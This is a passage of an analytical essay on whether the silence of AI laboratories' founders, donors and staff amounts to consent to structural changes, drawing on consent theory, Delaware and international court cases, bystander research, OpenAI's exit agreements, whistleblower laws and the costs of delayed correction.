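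Lackey argues, more importantly, that objecting is often a luxury, and that how much of a duty a person has to object can depend on their social status. A prisoner risks far more by contradicting a guard than a guard does by contradicting a prisoner, so it would be strange to give both the same duty.

Klieber also prefers to interpret silence case by case, because some silences communicate dissent even when none of Goldberg's exceptions applies. Goldberg replies to this kind of objection that people rely on other defaults that have many exceptions. For example, they generally believe what others tell them unless they have a reason to doubt it.

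Goldberg is probably right about conversations among equals who can correct each other without risk. Lackey is more convincing where the speaker controls the listener's job or funding, as the head of an AI laboratory often does. But even if Goldberg is right, his argument is of limited help to a laboratory because it concerns statements of fact. If a chief executive writes that the laboratory has set up a company, and the recipient says nothing, the argument lets the chief executive presume that the recipient believes it, but not that the recipient permits it.

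### A founder who helped his replacement

Judges also infer acceptance without a call for objections like Jones's, though they often rely on more than silence. Eldon Klaassen founded Allegro, which makes software for energy traders, in 1984 and owned nearly all of it until outside investors put in $40 million in 2007 and 2008. Allegro then missed its revenue forecasts by a wide margin. In September 2012 two directors warned Klaassen that his job was at risk, and on 1 November the other four board members removed him as chief executive. They had not told him about the vote beforehand, and one of them, his replacement Raymond Hood, had given him a false reason for inviting the company's lawyer to the meeting.

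Klaassen sued on 5 June 2013, seven months later, arguing that this deception made his removal invalid. In the Delaware Supreme Court's *Klaassen v. Allegro Development, et al* (2014), the judges did not decide whether he was right about that, because they held that he had acquiesced. Under the test they applied, a person must first have full knowledge of their rights and of the material facts. They then acquiesce if they do any one of these things:

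- remain inactive for a considerable time;
- freely do something that amounts to recognising the act;
- behave in a way that is inconsistent with challenging it later, and so lead the other side to believe that they have approved it.

They do not have to intend to approve anything, and the other side does not have to show that it suffered as a result.

In those seven months, Klaassen offered to help Hood learn the business, negotiated a consultancy in which he would report to the chief executive, and commented on Hood's employment contract. In December he signed a document removing Hood from the audit committee, which made sense only if Hood was now chief executive, because the company's rules did not allow employees to sit on that committee.

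Klaassen was plainly unhappy throughout. Within a month of his removal he told ExxonMobil, a major customer, that Allegro was in a "bitter shareholder dispute", and he later criticised the management at events he held for employees. The judges thought his colleagues could see that he was displeased but could not tell that he was contesting the removal. Klaassen said the consultancy talks had been a ploy to stay involved while he negotiated to buy out the investors. The judges said he had not substantiated this and that his intentions were immaterial anyway.

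Seven months is not long, and Klaassen's conduct probably mattered more than the time that passed. An early stakeholder who complains about a new direction while serving on the committees that carry it out similarly risks being treated as having agreed to it.

### Investors who watched a company borrow

Lehman Brothers and the fund manager T. Rowe Price did much less than Klaassen and still lost. They held preferred shares in Spanish Broadcasting System, a radio and television company. The shares carried a dividend of 10.75 per cent a year, payable quarterly. If dividends were "in arrears and unpaid" for four consecutive quarters, the shareholders could elect two directors and the company could not take on certain new debts. In 2009 the company ran short of cash and began paying only one instalment in four. The investors later argued that this had triggered the clause by July 2010 at the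 latest, because some dividends had been overdue for four quarters by then. The company thought the clause applied only if it missed four payments in a row. The judge found the wording ambiguous and did not choose between the two readings.

On 6 May 2011 the company announced that it would borrow $8 million to buy a television station in Houston, and it completed the deal on 1 August. On 27 January 2012 it announced that it would issue $275 million of notes to refinance older debt, and it issued them on 7 February. Lehman held about 38 per cent of the preferred shares and T. Rowe Price about 14 per cent. Either could have demanded an election for the two board seats, but neither did, and neither objected to the borrowing. Lehman sued in February 2013, 21 months after the first announcement, and T. Rowe Price followed in June. But it was their silence before each deal closed that hurt them,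 about twelve weeks in the first case and eleven days in the second.

In *Lehman Brothers Holdings Inc. v. Spanish Broadcasting System, Inc.* (2014), Vice Chancellor Glasscock of the Delaware Court of Chancery rejected the investors' claims against the company because they had acquiesced. He treated acquiescence as a kind of estoppel. The company had to show that the investors knew their rights but kept silent, and that they knew or expected it would probably rely on their silence. It also had to show that it knew of their silence and relied on it to its detriment. The company could not use laches, a defense based on unreasonable delay, because the investors wanted damages, which are not equitable relief, and had sued within the three years allowed for contract claims.

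The hardest question was what the investors knew. T. Rowe Price said it first understood in November 2012 that the clause might apply. Lehman said its staff had believed the company was still paying dividends in the form of extra shares. Glasscock held both to what they should have known. The terms of the shares and the missed dividends were public, and he thought any prudent investor with a large stake would have noticed when the payments stopped. He also accepted that, if anyone had objected in time, the company could have negotiated, given up the borrowing, or asked a court to interpret the clause first. In *Lehman Brothers Holdings Inc. v. Spanish Broadcasting System, Inc.* (2014), a short order issued that December, the Delaware Supreme Court found no error in his ruling on acquiescence.

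Glasscock wrote that he might have reached a different result for a small investor whom nobody would expect to monitor the company closely, or for one without the power to demand an election. Lackey similarly argues that the duty to speak depends on a person's position, although Glasscock was thinking of resources and formal powers, and Lackey mainly of oppression.

### A state that did not protest against a map

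The silence in the International Court of Justice's *Case Concerning the Temple of Preah Vihear* (1962) lasted fifty years. The temple stands on a clifftop on the border between Thailand and Cambodia. In 1904 France, which then conducted Cambodia's foreign relations, agreed with Siam (now Thailand) that the frontier there would follow the watershed and that a joint commission would work out the exact line. Siam lacked the means to draw the maps, so it asked French officers to do it. In 1908 it received fifty sets of eleven maps, and one map in each set put the temple in Cambodia. The joint commission had stopped meeting by then and never approved this map, so the court accepted that it was not binding when the French produced it.

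Siam then missed one opportunity after another to dispute the map:

| Year | What happened | Siam's response |
|---|---|---|
| 1908 | The maps arrived | Prince Damrong, the interior minister, thanked the French and asked for fifteen more copies of each |
| 1930 | A French official received Damrong at the temple, with the French flag flying | No protest |
| 1934–35 | Siam's own survey found that the map departed from the watershed | It kept using the map, and in 1937 made another that put the temple in Cambodia |
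| 1947 | A commission in Washington heard its complaints about the frontier | It complained about several other areas but not the temple |
| 1949–50 | France sent notes about Thai keepers at the temple | No reply |

Thailand first questioned the map in talks with Cambodia in 1958. In 1962 the court decided by nine votes to three that the temple was in Cambodia. The judges held that the arrival of the maps had "called for some reaction, within a reasonable period", and that Siam had acquiesced by not reacting. They quoted a Latin maxim that is usually shortened to "silence means consent". The full version says roughly that someone who keeps silent seems to consent if they ought to have spoken and were able to.

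The judges also held that even if Siam had not accepted the map in 1908, it could no longer deny having agreed to it. This was because Siam had enjoyed the benefits of the treaty for fifty years, including a stable frontier, while France and Cambodia relied on its acceptance.

Thailand argued that only minor officials had seen the maps, but the judges found that two senior ministers had. It argued that it had been mistaken about the watershed, but it had accepted the maps without checking them. It also argued that it had possessed the temple all along and so had no need to protest, but the judges did not think that the acts of local officials could outweigh the central government's consistent attitude. Thailand's last argument is understandable, and an early stakeholder could easily make the same mistake. A founder who still sits on a board may see no reason to contest a document that moves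 the board's powers elsewhere.

When the judges discussed the 1930 visit, they did not consider how protesting might have harmed a small state with a colonial power next door. Lackey would probably have considered this first.

### An unanswered email about a new structure

Suppose a non-profit AI laboratory emails its early donors to say it is moving its staff and models into a new company that can take outside investment. It attaches a draft term sheet and offers to discuss the plan. One donor reads the email and does not reply.

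The laboratory has told the donor about its plan and offered to discuss it, but it has not asked for consent. A donor without a vote may reasonably think that the decision belongs to the board.

The email also gives no deadline for objecting, and the laboratory might sign with investors next week or next year. The donor doesn't know whether a reply would count as an objection or whether an objection would have to go to the board in some particular form.

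Objecting by email takes a minute, but understanding a term sheet well enough to know whether to object may take a lawyer and several days, which is manageable for a wealthy donor but perhaps not for a small one.

The risk of objecting depends most on who receives the email. A donor who has finished giving risks little more than an awkward exchange. But an employee who will hold shares in the new company, or whose visa depends on working there, could lose a great deal by objecting to the same email.

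By Simmons's standard, nobody who ignored this email consented to the new structure, because the email fails the first three conditions for every recipient. A properly drafted notice could meet those conditions, but the laboratory would still have to address the employee's fear.

A court could treat the donor much more harshly. Silence after a clear email is good evidence that the donor knew of the plan. If the donor went on to advise the new company's chief executive, a judge who followed *Klaassen* could find that the donor had recognised the change by doing so. If the laboratory signed with investors because nobody had objected, a judge who followed *Lehman* might reject even a claim for damages. The donor's best answer would be that the email left out the material facts. Delaware's test in *Klaassen* requires full knowledge of those facts, and Glasscock could impute knowledge to Lehman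 and T. Rowe Price only because all the facts they needed were public.

### Where the moral and legal answers part

Simmons allows that people can acquire obligations without consenting. Someone who joins a game of baseball may have to accept the umpire's decisions without having agreed to, because it would be wrong to take part and then ignore them. He says that such acts "imply consent", which is a confusing label because they are not consent, but the idea fits *Lehman* well. The investors had not given the company permission to borrow, and they said they had not realised there was anything to object to. They lost because the company had relied on their silence when it borrowed, so a ruling that someone acquiesced should not be read as a finding that they approved.

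Some philosophers would bring the two answers closer together. Davis (2017), in *Locke, Simmons, and Consent*, takes what he calls a lawyerly approach and treats tacit consent as a reasonable presumption of actual consent, which the person can rebut. On that view, the donor could reply that nobody had asked. Courts can be stricter, since Klaassen would still have lost if he had proved that he never meant to accept his removal. Cíbik (2022), in *Tacit consent and political legitimacy*, defends a broader definition of tacit consent as the absence of active dissent. That definition was designed for governments, and if it were applied unqualified to the email, it would count busy and frightened recipients as consenting along with contented ones.

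Morality can also be stricter than the law about silence. Jones's board members are bound as soon as he closes the discussion. If one of them changed her mind that afternoon, before anyone had rearranged their week, a judge would find no considerable delay, later conduct or reliance, but the member would still have broken an agreement.

### Why one person's silence does not speak for the beneficiaries

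A charity's donors are not usually the people it is meant to benefit. If a laboratory holds its property for the public, a donor who ignores an email, or even replies "I agree", gives up at most their own right to complain. This follows from Simmons's definition, since people can consent to give away only their own freedoms. Locke argued similarly that people cannot submit to a tyrant's absolute power, even by agreement, because they do not have that power over their own lives.

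The contract in *Lehman* had such a rule, which barred the company from waiving the consequences of unpaid dividends for any shareholder without that shareholder's consent. Lehman and T. Rowe Price together held about half of the preferred shares, but they could not have waived the other holders' rights.

Siam's silence bound millions of people who had never seen the map, including many not yet born in 1908. But a government has authority to act for its country in dealings with other states, so the judges could treat the conduct of Damrong and his colleagues as Siam's own. Donors and founders have no such authority to act for the public. The intended beneficiaries of an AI project may number in the billions, and most will never receive an email about its corporate structure, so their silence does not meet even the first of Simmons's conditions.

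## Why early stakeholders do not object

Unlike the public, an AI project's founders, donors, directors and employees usually hear about a change in its structure, but many say nothing even when it worries them. They may see only a series of small steps, or be reassured because everyone else seems calm. Some fear for their money or position, and others have signed contracts that forbid them to speak. The evidence for these causes is uneven, and the experiment most relevant to gradual change has failed to replicate.

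### Steps too small to fight over

Gino and Bazerman (2009), in *When misconduct goes unnoticed*, tested whether people tolerate misconduct more readily when it grows slowly. They showed 76 people photographs of a jar that always held about $10 in pennies and asked them to approve or reject estimates of the amount. For half the participants, the estimates stayed accurate for ten rounds and then jumped to about $14. For the others, the estimates rose by about 40 cents a round and reached $14 at the same point. Everyone then judged the same six inflated estimates.

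Participants earned 4 per cent of any estimate they approved, but first they had to sign a statement that they believed it was accurate to within 10 per cent. Each approval had a one-in-ten chance of being checked, and participants lost $5 if the estimate was too far out. Approving an inflated estimate of $14 was therefore worth about 6 cents on average. People who had seen the estimates rise gradually approved 52 per cent of the inflated ones, while those who had seen them jump approved 24 per cent. Gino and Bazerman reported the same pattern in three more experiments. In the last, 65 people earned a dollar for each correct judgement and so had no reason to approve a bad estimate, but the approval rates were still 19 per cent after a gradual rise and 3 per cent after a jump.

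These results would be very good evidence about drift if they were reliable, but Bazerman no longer thinks they are. In February 2025 he wrote on Many Co-Authors, a website where Francesca Gino's collaborators account for their joint papers, that he had taken part in a direct replication of one of the studies and it had not confirmed the original result. He said he had "lost faith in the paper's claims". He also reported that Gino had helped collect the data for all four studies and that he had never had access to the raw data. Data Colada, a blog about research methods, has published evidence of fraud in four other papers that Gino co-wrote. She continues to claim her innocence, as Bazerman's book *Inside an Academic Scandal* notes.

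Experiments on people's own wrongdoing have produced conflicting results. One project, described in the Association for Psychological Science's *The Slippery-Slope Effect*, found that people cheated at double the rate when the opportunities started small and grew. But in four experiments on bribery, *The Road to Bribery and Corruption* found that participants were more likely to commit severe corruption when they could do so at once than when they had worked up to it. In any case, someone tempted to cheat is in a different position from someone watching a colleague.

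People may stay quiet about small steps even when they notice them. Each objection means at least an awkward conversation, while any one step does little harm. A donor who would readily confront a laboratory to stop it from selling a secret model may not want to do so over one delayed release. Reassurances, such as the several Musk received in 2017, make each step look even smaller.

The best-known real case is the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, which the sociologist Diane Vaughan reconstructed in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). Rubber O-rings sealed the joints of the shuttle's booster rockets, and the designers had assumed hot gas would not damage them. After the second flight, in November 1981, engineers found that gas had eroded one of the rings. They ran tests, worked out that a ring could lose more material than that and still seal, and classed the erosion as an acceptable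 risk. As later flights came back with more damage, NASA and the manufacturer, Morton Thiokol, kept widening the range they regarded as normal. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance, in which a group accepts one departure from its standard, nothing terrible happens, and it judges the next departure against the new standard.

On the evening of 27 January 1986, with very cold weather forecast, Thiokol's engineers advised NASA on a conference call not to launch Challenger below 53°F, the temperature of the coldest previous launch. NASA managers disputed this advice. Thiokol's managers left the call to confer, overruled their engineers and came back to recommend a launch. A NASA manager then asked whether anyone on the line disagreed, and nobody spoke. Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers who had argued hardest against the launch, later testified that nobody had polled him and that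 it had clearly become a management decision. Challenger broke up 73 seconds into its flight the next day, and all seven people aboard died.

The main criticism of Vaughan is that she uses culture to explain what power explains better. Charles Perrow, a sociologist who studied industrial accidents, argued that managers under pressure to launch had simply overruled engineers who saw the danger. Boisjoly had warned his superiors in writing six months earlier that the joint could cause deaths, so he had clearly not come to see the damage as normal. Perrow is persuasive about the evening before the launch, but Vaughan is more persuasive about the preceding years, when engineers who were neither frightened nor corrupt helped to approve one flight after another. Vaughan also studied only one case, which ended in disaster, so her work cannot show how often organisations relax a standard and turn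 out to be right.

### Taking other people's calm as evidence

In 1968 the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley asked male students to fill in a questionnaire in a small room, and let smoke in through a vent. Of the 24 students who were alone, 18 left to report it. Ten others each sat with two of the experimenters' assistants, who glanced at the smoke, shrugged and went on writing. Only one of those ten reported it. Latané and Darley also tested eight groups of three ordinary participants, and someone reported the smoke in three of them. If each person in a group had been as likely to act as a person alone, someone would have reported the smoke in about 98 per cent of groups (1 − 0.25³).

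The students who stayed put had decided that the smoke was steam or vapour from the air conditioning, and one or two took it for a "truth gas" meant to make them answer honestly. They did not describe themselves as afraid to speak. Each had seen that the others were not alarmed and concluded that there was no reason to be.

This research has held up well. Barleben and O’Mahony's *Bystander Effect* describes a 1981 review in which people helped more often alone than in groups in 48 of 56 comparisons. Fischer, Krueger and colleagues (2011), in *The Bystander-Effect*, combined 105 results from more than 7,700 participants and found a small to moderate effect in the same direction (−0.35 standard deviations).

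They also found that the effect was weaker when the danger was obvious. In an experiment described by the British Psychological Society, participants watched a man become violent towards a woman. When he was small, 50 per cent of those who were alone went to help, but only 6 per cent of those with a companion did. When he was large and plainly dangerous, the figures were 44 and 40 per cent. *Bystanders and the Murder of George Floyd* cites an analysis of security-camera footage from three countries in which someone intervened in nine out of ten violent incidents. This does not contradict the laboratory work, because with enough people present, somebody may well step in even if each person is less likely to.

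A change in a company's articles is more like smoke filling a room than an attack by a violent man, because it is ambiguous and nobody is visibly hurt. However, directors have months to think and can telephone one another, and Fischer and colleagues found a weaker bystander effect among people who were not strangers.

There is also some direct evidence from boards. Westphal and Bednar (2005), in *Pluralistic ignorance in corporate boards and firms' strategic persistence*, surveyed outside directors (those who do not work for the company) at medium-sized American firms. When a firm was doing badly, these directors tended to underestimate how many of their colleagues shared their doubts about its strategy, an error psychologists call pluralistic ignorance. They therefore kept the doubts to themselves, and the board was less likely to change course. The problem was smaller on boards where more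 of the directors were friends. A survey cannot establish causes as firmly as an experiment can, but the people surveyed were actually responsible for overseeing firms.

The Stanford Social Innovation Review describes a small non-profit in Denver that campaigned for legal needle exchange in the 1990s. After the city council refused, one forceful board member proposed running an illegal programme. The others attended months of planning meetings without objecting. Mary Seawell, the vice president, assumed that she was the only one with doubts. When she finally spoke, several others immediately agreed with her. The quarrel that followed started the decline that ended the organisation, so those who had kept quiet to avoid a row had reason to fear one.

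### Fear of losing money or standing

Seawell's colleagues did not know what the others thought, but many employees keep a concern from their superiors even when they know that colleagues share it. Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003), in *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*, interviewed 40 people who worked full time in consulting, finance and other industries while studying for a business degree. Thirty-four remembered at least one time when they felt unable to raise an important issue with a superior. Of those, 26 said that colleagues knew about the issue and were also uncomfortable raising it.

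The most common subject was the poor performance of a colleague or boss, followed by problems with how the organisation worked. Fewer people mentioned disagreement with company policies or decisions (22.5 per cent) or questions of ethics and fairness (20 per cent), which are closer to what an early stakeholder in an AI project might want to raise. They gave these reasons, and most gave more than one:

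| What they feared or expected | Share of the 40 |
|---|---|
| Other people would see them as a troublemaker or complainer | 30% |
| They would damage a relationship they depended on | 27.5% |
| Speaking up would make no difference | 25% |
| They would lose their job, a promotion or some other benefit | 22.5% |
| They would upset or harm someone else | 20% |

Almost a third also said they kept quiet because they were inexperienced or junior. Fear of punishment ranked fairly low among the reasons given. One consultant said she worried less about promotion than about whether she would "become an outcast in the family". A promise not to dismiss anyone for objecting therefore addresses only part of the problem.

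A study of forty business students who volunteered for interviews, with a restaurant voucher as the raffle prize, cannot show how common silence is among employees in general, but later research supports part of its explanation. NYU Stern's *Why Employees Often Don't Speak Up* describes a laboratory experiment and two surveys in which a sense of powerlessness played a key part. These findings don't carry over easily to donors and founders, who often have no boss. Musk had left OpenAI's board and could easily afford lawyers, so fear of punishment is a poor explanation for his delay.

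Financial interest is a much better explanation for staff at AI companies, whose shares can be worth far more than their salaries. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 after four months and wrote that AI developers sincerely think their technology might wipe out humanity this decade. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), staff must stay for six months before they start to own their shares outright, so he left with none and said he had nothing to gain from raising the company's value. He still held shares in OpenAI, his previous employer. Someone due to receive several more years of Anthropic shares would have had a harder choice.

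Coxon also claimed that executives and senior researchers voice fears in private that they tone down in the press, as Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reported. Fortune (2026) quoted another researcher as saying that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". If both accounts are right, low rank cannot be the main reason for reticence in these companies, since the most influential people are also holding back. But some staff feel able to speak. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon while still employed there.

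### OpenAI's exit agreements

A company can also give people a financial reason to stay silent. In May 2024 the news site Vox revealed that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to sign an agreement that forbade them to criticise the company for the rest of their lives, or even to acknowledge that the agreement existed (quoted in Willison, 2024). Anyone who refused to sign it, or who later broke it, could lose all their vested equity (shares they had already earned), which was likely to be worth millions of dollars.

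Employees had to decide whether to sign "in relatively short order", according to AllSides' *Leaked OpenAI documents reveal aggressive tactics toward former employees* (2024). Vox had seen two cases in which the papers expired after seven days, which left little time to find a lawyer and weigh the risk of losing most of one's savings. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on AI governance at OpenAI, refused to sign even though he expected to lose most of his family's wealth.

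Sam Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. In a post quoted in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*, he called the provision embarrassing and wrote, "i did not know this was happening and i should have". Vox then reported that in 2023 Altman had signed company documents with provisions allowing equity to be canceled. He may have signed them without reading them closely. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, said in a memo quoted by Windows Central that his team had noticed the problem about a month before.

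On 23 May OpenAI told former employees that it "has not canceled, and will not cancel, any vested units", whether or not they had signed, as Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported. It also dropped the ban on criticism from its standard exit papers and released former employees from it, except where both sides had promised not to criticise each other. Former employees still had to keep company information confidential. Within two weeks a group of current and former employees, including Kokotajlo, complained publicly about OpenAI's priorities and its treatment of critics (Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* quotes some of what they said).

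The threat could silence former employees even though OpenAI never carried it out, because they had no way of knowing that it wouldn't. A company does not have to enforce a clause that everyone obeys out of fear. The ban on mentioning the agreement probably misled outsiders more than the ban on criticism did. A donor or journalist who did not know about the agreement, and saw that few former employees criticized OpenAI, could reasonably have taken that as a good sign.

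### What whistleblower laws protect

California and the European Union have since given some AI workers legal protection if they report problems. California did this through the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, and the EU did it by extending its 2019 whistleblower directive to breaches of the AI Act.

| | California | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| In force for AI | Since January 2026 | Since August 2026 |
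| Who has protection | Employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents | Workers, contractors, former staff, shareholders and board members, among others |
| What they can report | A specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the Act | A breach of the AI Act or of certain other EU laws |
| Whom they can tell | The state attorney general, federal authorities, or people in the company with power over them or the issue | The company or a public authority, and the press only under certain conditions |

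Both laws prohibit employers from using a contract to remove the protection, so an exit agreement like OpenAI's could not lawfully prevent a report that either law covers. The largest developers in California must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give anyone who uses it monthly updates on what they are doing about the report.

California's whistleblower protection is narrow. The Act defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. An accountant who sees charitable money being misused would have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law, which covers suspected violations of law. Contractors and directors do not count as covered employees, and the Act does not protect anyone for talking to a newspaper.

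The European rules cover many more people, but national courts and authorities in Europe enforce them, so they may not help an engineer in San Francisco. The rules generally protect someone who goes to the press only if they first reported the breach to an authority and no adequate action followed within a set period, or if they have good reason to think that the danger is imminent or that an official report would backfire.

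Neither law is much use against drift that breaks no rule. A laboratory that publishes less each year, or moves its staff into a subsidiary, may be abandoning its purpose without endangering anyone or breaching the AI Act. The laws also don't cover donors, unless they are shareholders or have some other working connection with the organisation.

People who are not covered by these laws, or do not trust them, can still talk to reporters anonymously. In November 2026, the Axios article "Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release" reported that many employees of the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be safely released. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted training to stop. In public responses, OpenAI said that new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said that it might slow down or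 hold back.

The unnamed employees got an answer, and colleagues who had felt alone with the same worry could now see that others shared it. But readers cannot tell how many employees "many" refers to, or how senior they are. None of the employees has objected on record under their own name. If the companies later say that a particular researcher never complained, that researcher will find it hard to cite an anonymous conversation with a reporter in reply.

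### When silence does mean agreement

Some people say nothing because they are content or do not care. About half of the 40 people Milliken and colleagues interviewed said they were generally comfortable raising concerns at work, and six had never felt unable to. If people like that say nothing when a laboratory takes on investors, they most likely don't mind. Many donors support dozens of causes and read very few of the updates they receive.

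Staff may also want the change. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless he returned. They were willing to challenge the board, but a sale of employees' shares was pending, and its success probably depended on Altman's return. Some may have signed to protect the sale or because everyone around them had, so open support can be as hard to interpret as silence.

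Silence is stronger evidence of support when opponents are more likely to speak up. Suppose a chief executive thinks a director is equally likely to support or oppose a plan, and that supporters always stay quiet. If only one opponent in ten would also stay quiet, the director's silence raises the probability of support from 50 per cent to about 91 per cent. If nine opponents in ten would stay quiet, the probability rises only to about 53 per cent.

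Fear moves an organisation towards the second figure, because frightened opponents look just like supporters. Simmons gives a moral reason not to treat silence as consent when the consequences of objecting are too severe, and this is a practical one.

Because of pluralistic ignorance, it is a mistake to judge a plan by how many people raise no objection. The silence of eight directors is good evidence that a plan is sound if each reached a private view and saw no need to speak, but it may be no better evidence than the silence of one if they were watching one another for signs of alarm. A chief executive could find out which it was by asking them separately and in confidence.

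When change happens in small steps, a donor who stays silent may genuinely accept each one. Those acceptances together do not show that the donor accepted the end result, which nobody had described at the time.

A contractual ban on criticism differs in that people agree to stay silent before they know what they might object to. An OpenAI employee who signed the exit agreement in 2022 also promised not to criticise the $10 billion deal with Microsoft in 2023.

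## How delay makes correction more costly

A change in an AI laboratory's structure is easiest to reverse on the day the board approves it, when a second vote can cancel the first. If nobody objects, people start to plan around the change, and more of them would be harmed by reversing it as time passes. This reliance can lead to lock-in, where people keep an arrangement they would not choose again because they would lose more than they would gain by leaving it.

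### How an unchallenged decision gathers reliance

Suppose the non-profit laboratory that emailed its donors about a new company hears no objection and goes ahead.

Within weeks the company signs contracts with investors. Before that, the board could have dropped the plan on its own, but now it needs the investors' agreement or has to buy them out. Investors often ask for a veto over later changes too, and if the board grants one, it gives up part of its power to correct itself.

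The company then hires engineers who accept shares in place of some of their salary. They had no part in the decision, but they have a reason to resist a return to the old structure because it could make their shares worthless. Next, the company gains customers, including a clinic that builds its appointment system on the company's model. That system will stop working if the company stops selling access.

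Later decisions make correction harder still. Because the company expects revenue, it leases a data centre for ten years, closes its fundraising office and ends its programme of open releases. The people who ran the programme find other jobs. If a donor asked for the old laboratory back in the third year, the directors would have to rebuild it as well as dismantle the new one.

The cost of a reversal depends on what people would lose from now on, such as through unpaid wages, broken contracts and the end of services that customers cannot replace. Money already spent does not add to that cost. If a company has lost $50 million on a failed product, that money is gone whatever the board does next. Similarly, the size of Microsoft's investments in OpenAI does not measure what reversing OpenAI's restructuring would cost.

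### Lost evidence and changed position

When courts apply laches, they recognise two main kinds of harm from delay. The first is the loss of evidence, which makes a court more likely to get the facts wrong. The US Supreme Court described this in 1944 as when "evidence has been lost, memories have faded, and witnesses have disappeared". The second is a change of position, which means that the defendant has spent money or made commitments it would not have made if the claimant had sued promptly. This can happen even if no evidence has been lost.

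An organisation can greatly reduce the loss of evidence by keeping minutes and emails, but good records don't prevent a change of position. Someone who can prove exactly what a board decided eight years ago may still find that the company can't be taken apart without hurting its customers.

### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described a similar problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). When a technology is new, people can change it easily but do not know what harm it will do. By the time they know, it has become so much a part of the economy that changing it is slow and expensive. His example was a British royal commission that, in the early years of the motor car, thought the most serious problem was the dust cars threw up from untarred roads. The commissioners could not have foreseen what cars would do to cities, and by the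 time anyone could see it, the cities depended on cars.

Critics of the dilemma mainly object that knowledge and control do not follow such a fixed timetable. Wolfgang Liebert and Jan Schmidt argued in 2010 that people can often learn something useful about a technology early on by examining its developers' purposes. The history of leaded petrol supports their argument. Doctors warned about it in the 1920s, soon after it went on sale, but the last country to sell it for cars did not stop until 2021. The companies that sold it had a strong interest in continuing, which was a bigger obstacle than ignorance. Late control has also succeeded in some cases. Governments agreed in 1987 to cut the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, although refrigerators and aerosols all over the world used them.

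Collingridge still saw some hope of controlling technology. He recommended choosing technologies that people could modify cheaply if the choice turned out to be wrong, and keeping alternatives available.

His dilemma probably applies less strongly to a project's governance than to its technology, because a donor can compare a term sheet with a charter without predicting how society will use AI. But the donor may still not know whether a first step is a sensible exception or the start of something larger, and finding out can take years.

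### A worked example

Suppose an early stakeholder suspects that a laboratory is drifting. Correcting the drift is worth 10 units if it is real and nothing if it is not, and the laboratory pays for the correction either way. The correction would cost 1 unit in the first year, and the cost doubles every year while evidence of drift accumulates. The expected net gain from correcting in a given year is 10 times the stakeholder's confidence that the drift is real, minus that year's cost.

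| Year | Confidence that the drift is real | Cost | Expected net gain | Gain if cost grows by only 50% a year | Gain if the same confidence comes a year earlier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 40% | 2 | 2 | 2.5 | 4 |
| 3 | 60% | 4 | 2 | 3.8 | 4 |
| 4 | 80% | 8 | 0 | 4.6 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 95% | 16 | −6.5 | 4.4 | −6.5 |

The best time to act is in the second or third year, when the stakeholder is only 40 to 60 per cent sure. By the fourth year they are 80 per cent sure, but acting no longer brings any gain. A stakeholder who waits until the fifth year for complete proof will have waited too long, because the cost of correction is then 16 and a successful correction is worth only 10.

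Slower growth in cost makes much more difference to someone who waits. If the cost rises by half each year, it reaches only about 5 in the fifth year, and correction is still well worth making. Earlier information doubles the largest available gain, from 2 to 4, but it does not rescue anyone who waits until the fifth year. (The last column assumes that confidence stays at 95 per cent once it gets there.)

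The table follows a case in which the evidence keeps pointing the same way, which nobody can know in the first year. Sometimes it is better to wait. Suppose a free investigation could settle the question by the second year. Four times out of five it would find no drift, and the laboratory would spend nothing. Otherwise the laboratory would spend 2 to gain 10. The average net gain is 1.6, compared with 1 for acting immediately. If the investigation took until the fourth year, the average would fall to 0.4, and acting immediately would be better.

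In practice, costs tend to jump rather than double smoothly as they do in the example. Signing one investment contract might raise the cost from 1 to 8 overnight. The example also leaves out that the harm from drift may grow. If the value of correcting it doubled every year along with the cost, correction would become more worthwhile with time, so delay prevents correction only when reliance grows faster than the harm.

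### The states' case against Meta

Facebook (now Meta) bought Instagram for $1 billion in 2012 and WhatsApp for $19 billion in 2014, according to MediaPost's *Facebook Urges Court To Reject States' Request To Revive Antitrust Claims*. Forty-six states, the District of Columbia and Guam sued Facebook on 9 December 2020. They alleged that it had bought the two companies to remove possible competitors, and asked the court to order it to sell both.

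Judge James Boasberg dismissed the states' lawsuit against Meta in 2021, and the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the dismissal in *State of New York, et al. v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2023). Judge Randolph called the lawsuit "not only odd, but old". The statute the states relied on sets no time limit for the kind of order they wanted, so the judges applied laches, a doctrine that can bar claims brought after unreasonable delay. They rejected the states' argument that governments are exempt from it.

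The judges used the four-year limit for antitrust damages as a guide to how much delay was too much. The states had waited eight years to challenge Facebook's purchase of Instagram and six to challenge its purchase of WhatsApp. Both purchases were public knowledge. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal competition law, had investigated the Instagram deal and closed the investigation in August 2012 without taking action. When Facebook bought WhatsApp, analysts were already suggesting that it wanted to eliminate a potential competitor, the same allegation the states later made. The states had never argued in the lower court that they had a good reason for waiting.

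Facebook argued that the delay had harmed it because it had changed its position in the meantime, and the judges found proof of this in the states' own complaint. After buying Instagram, Facebook had matched people's accounts on the two services so it could use Facebook data to choose the ads they saw on Instagram. It had combined WhatsApp's data with data from its other products. It had also stopped work on Facebook Camera, its own photo-sharing app, and closed it in 2014. The states had described these changes to show how Facebook damaged competition, but the judges thought they also showed how much harder a break-up had become.

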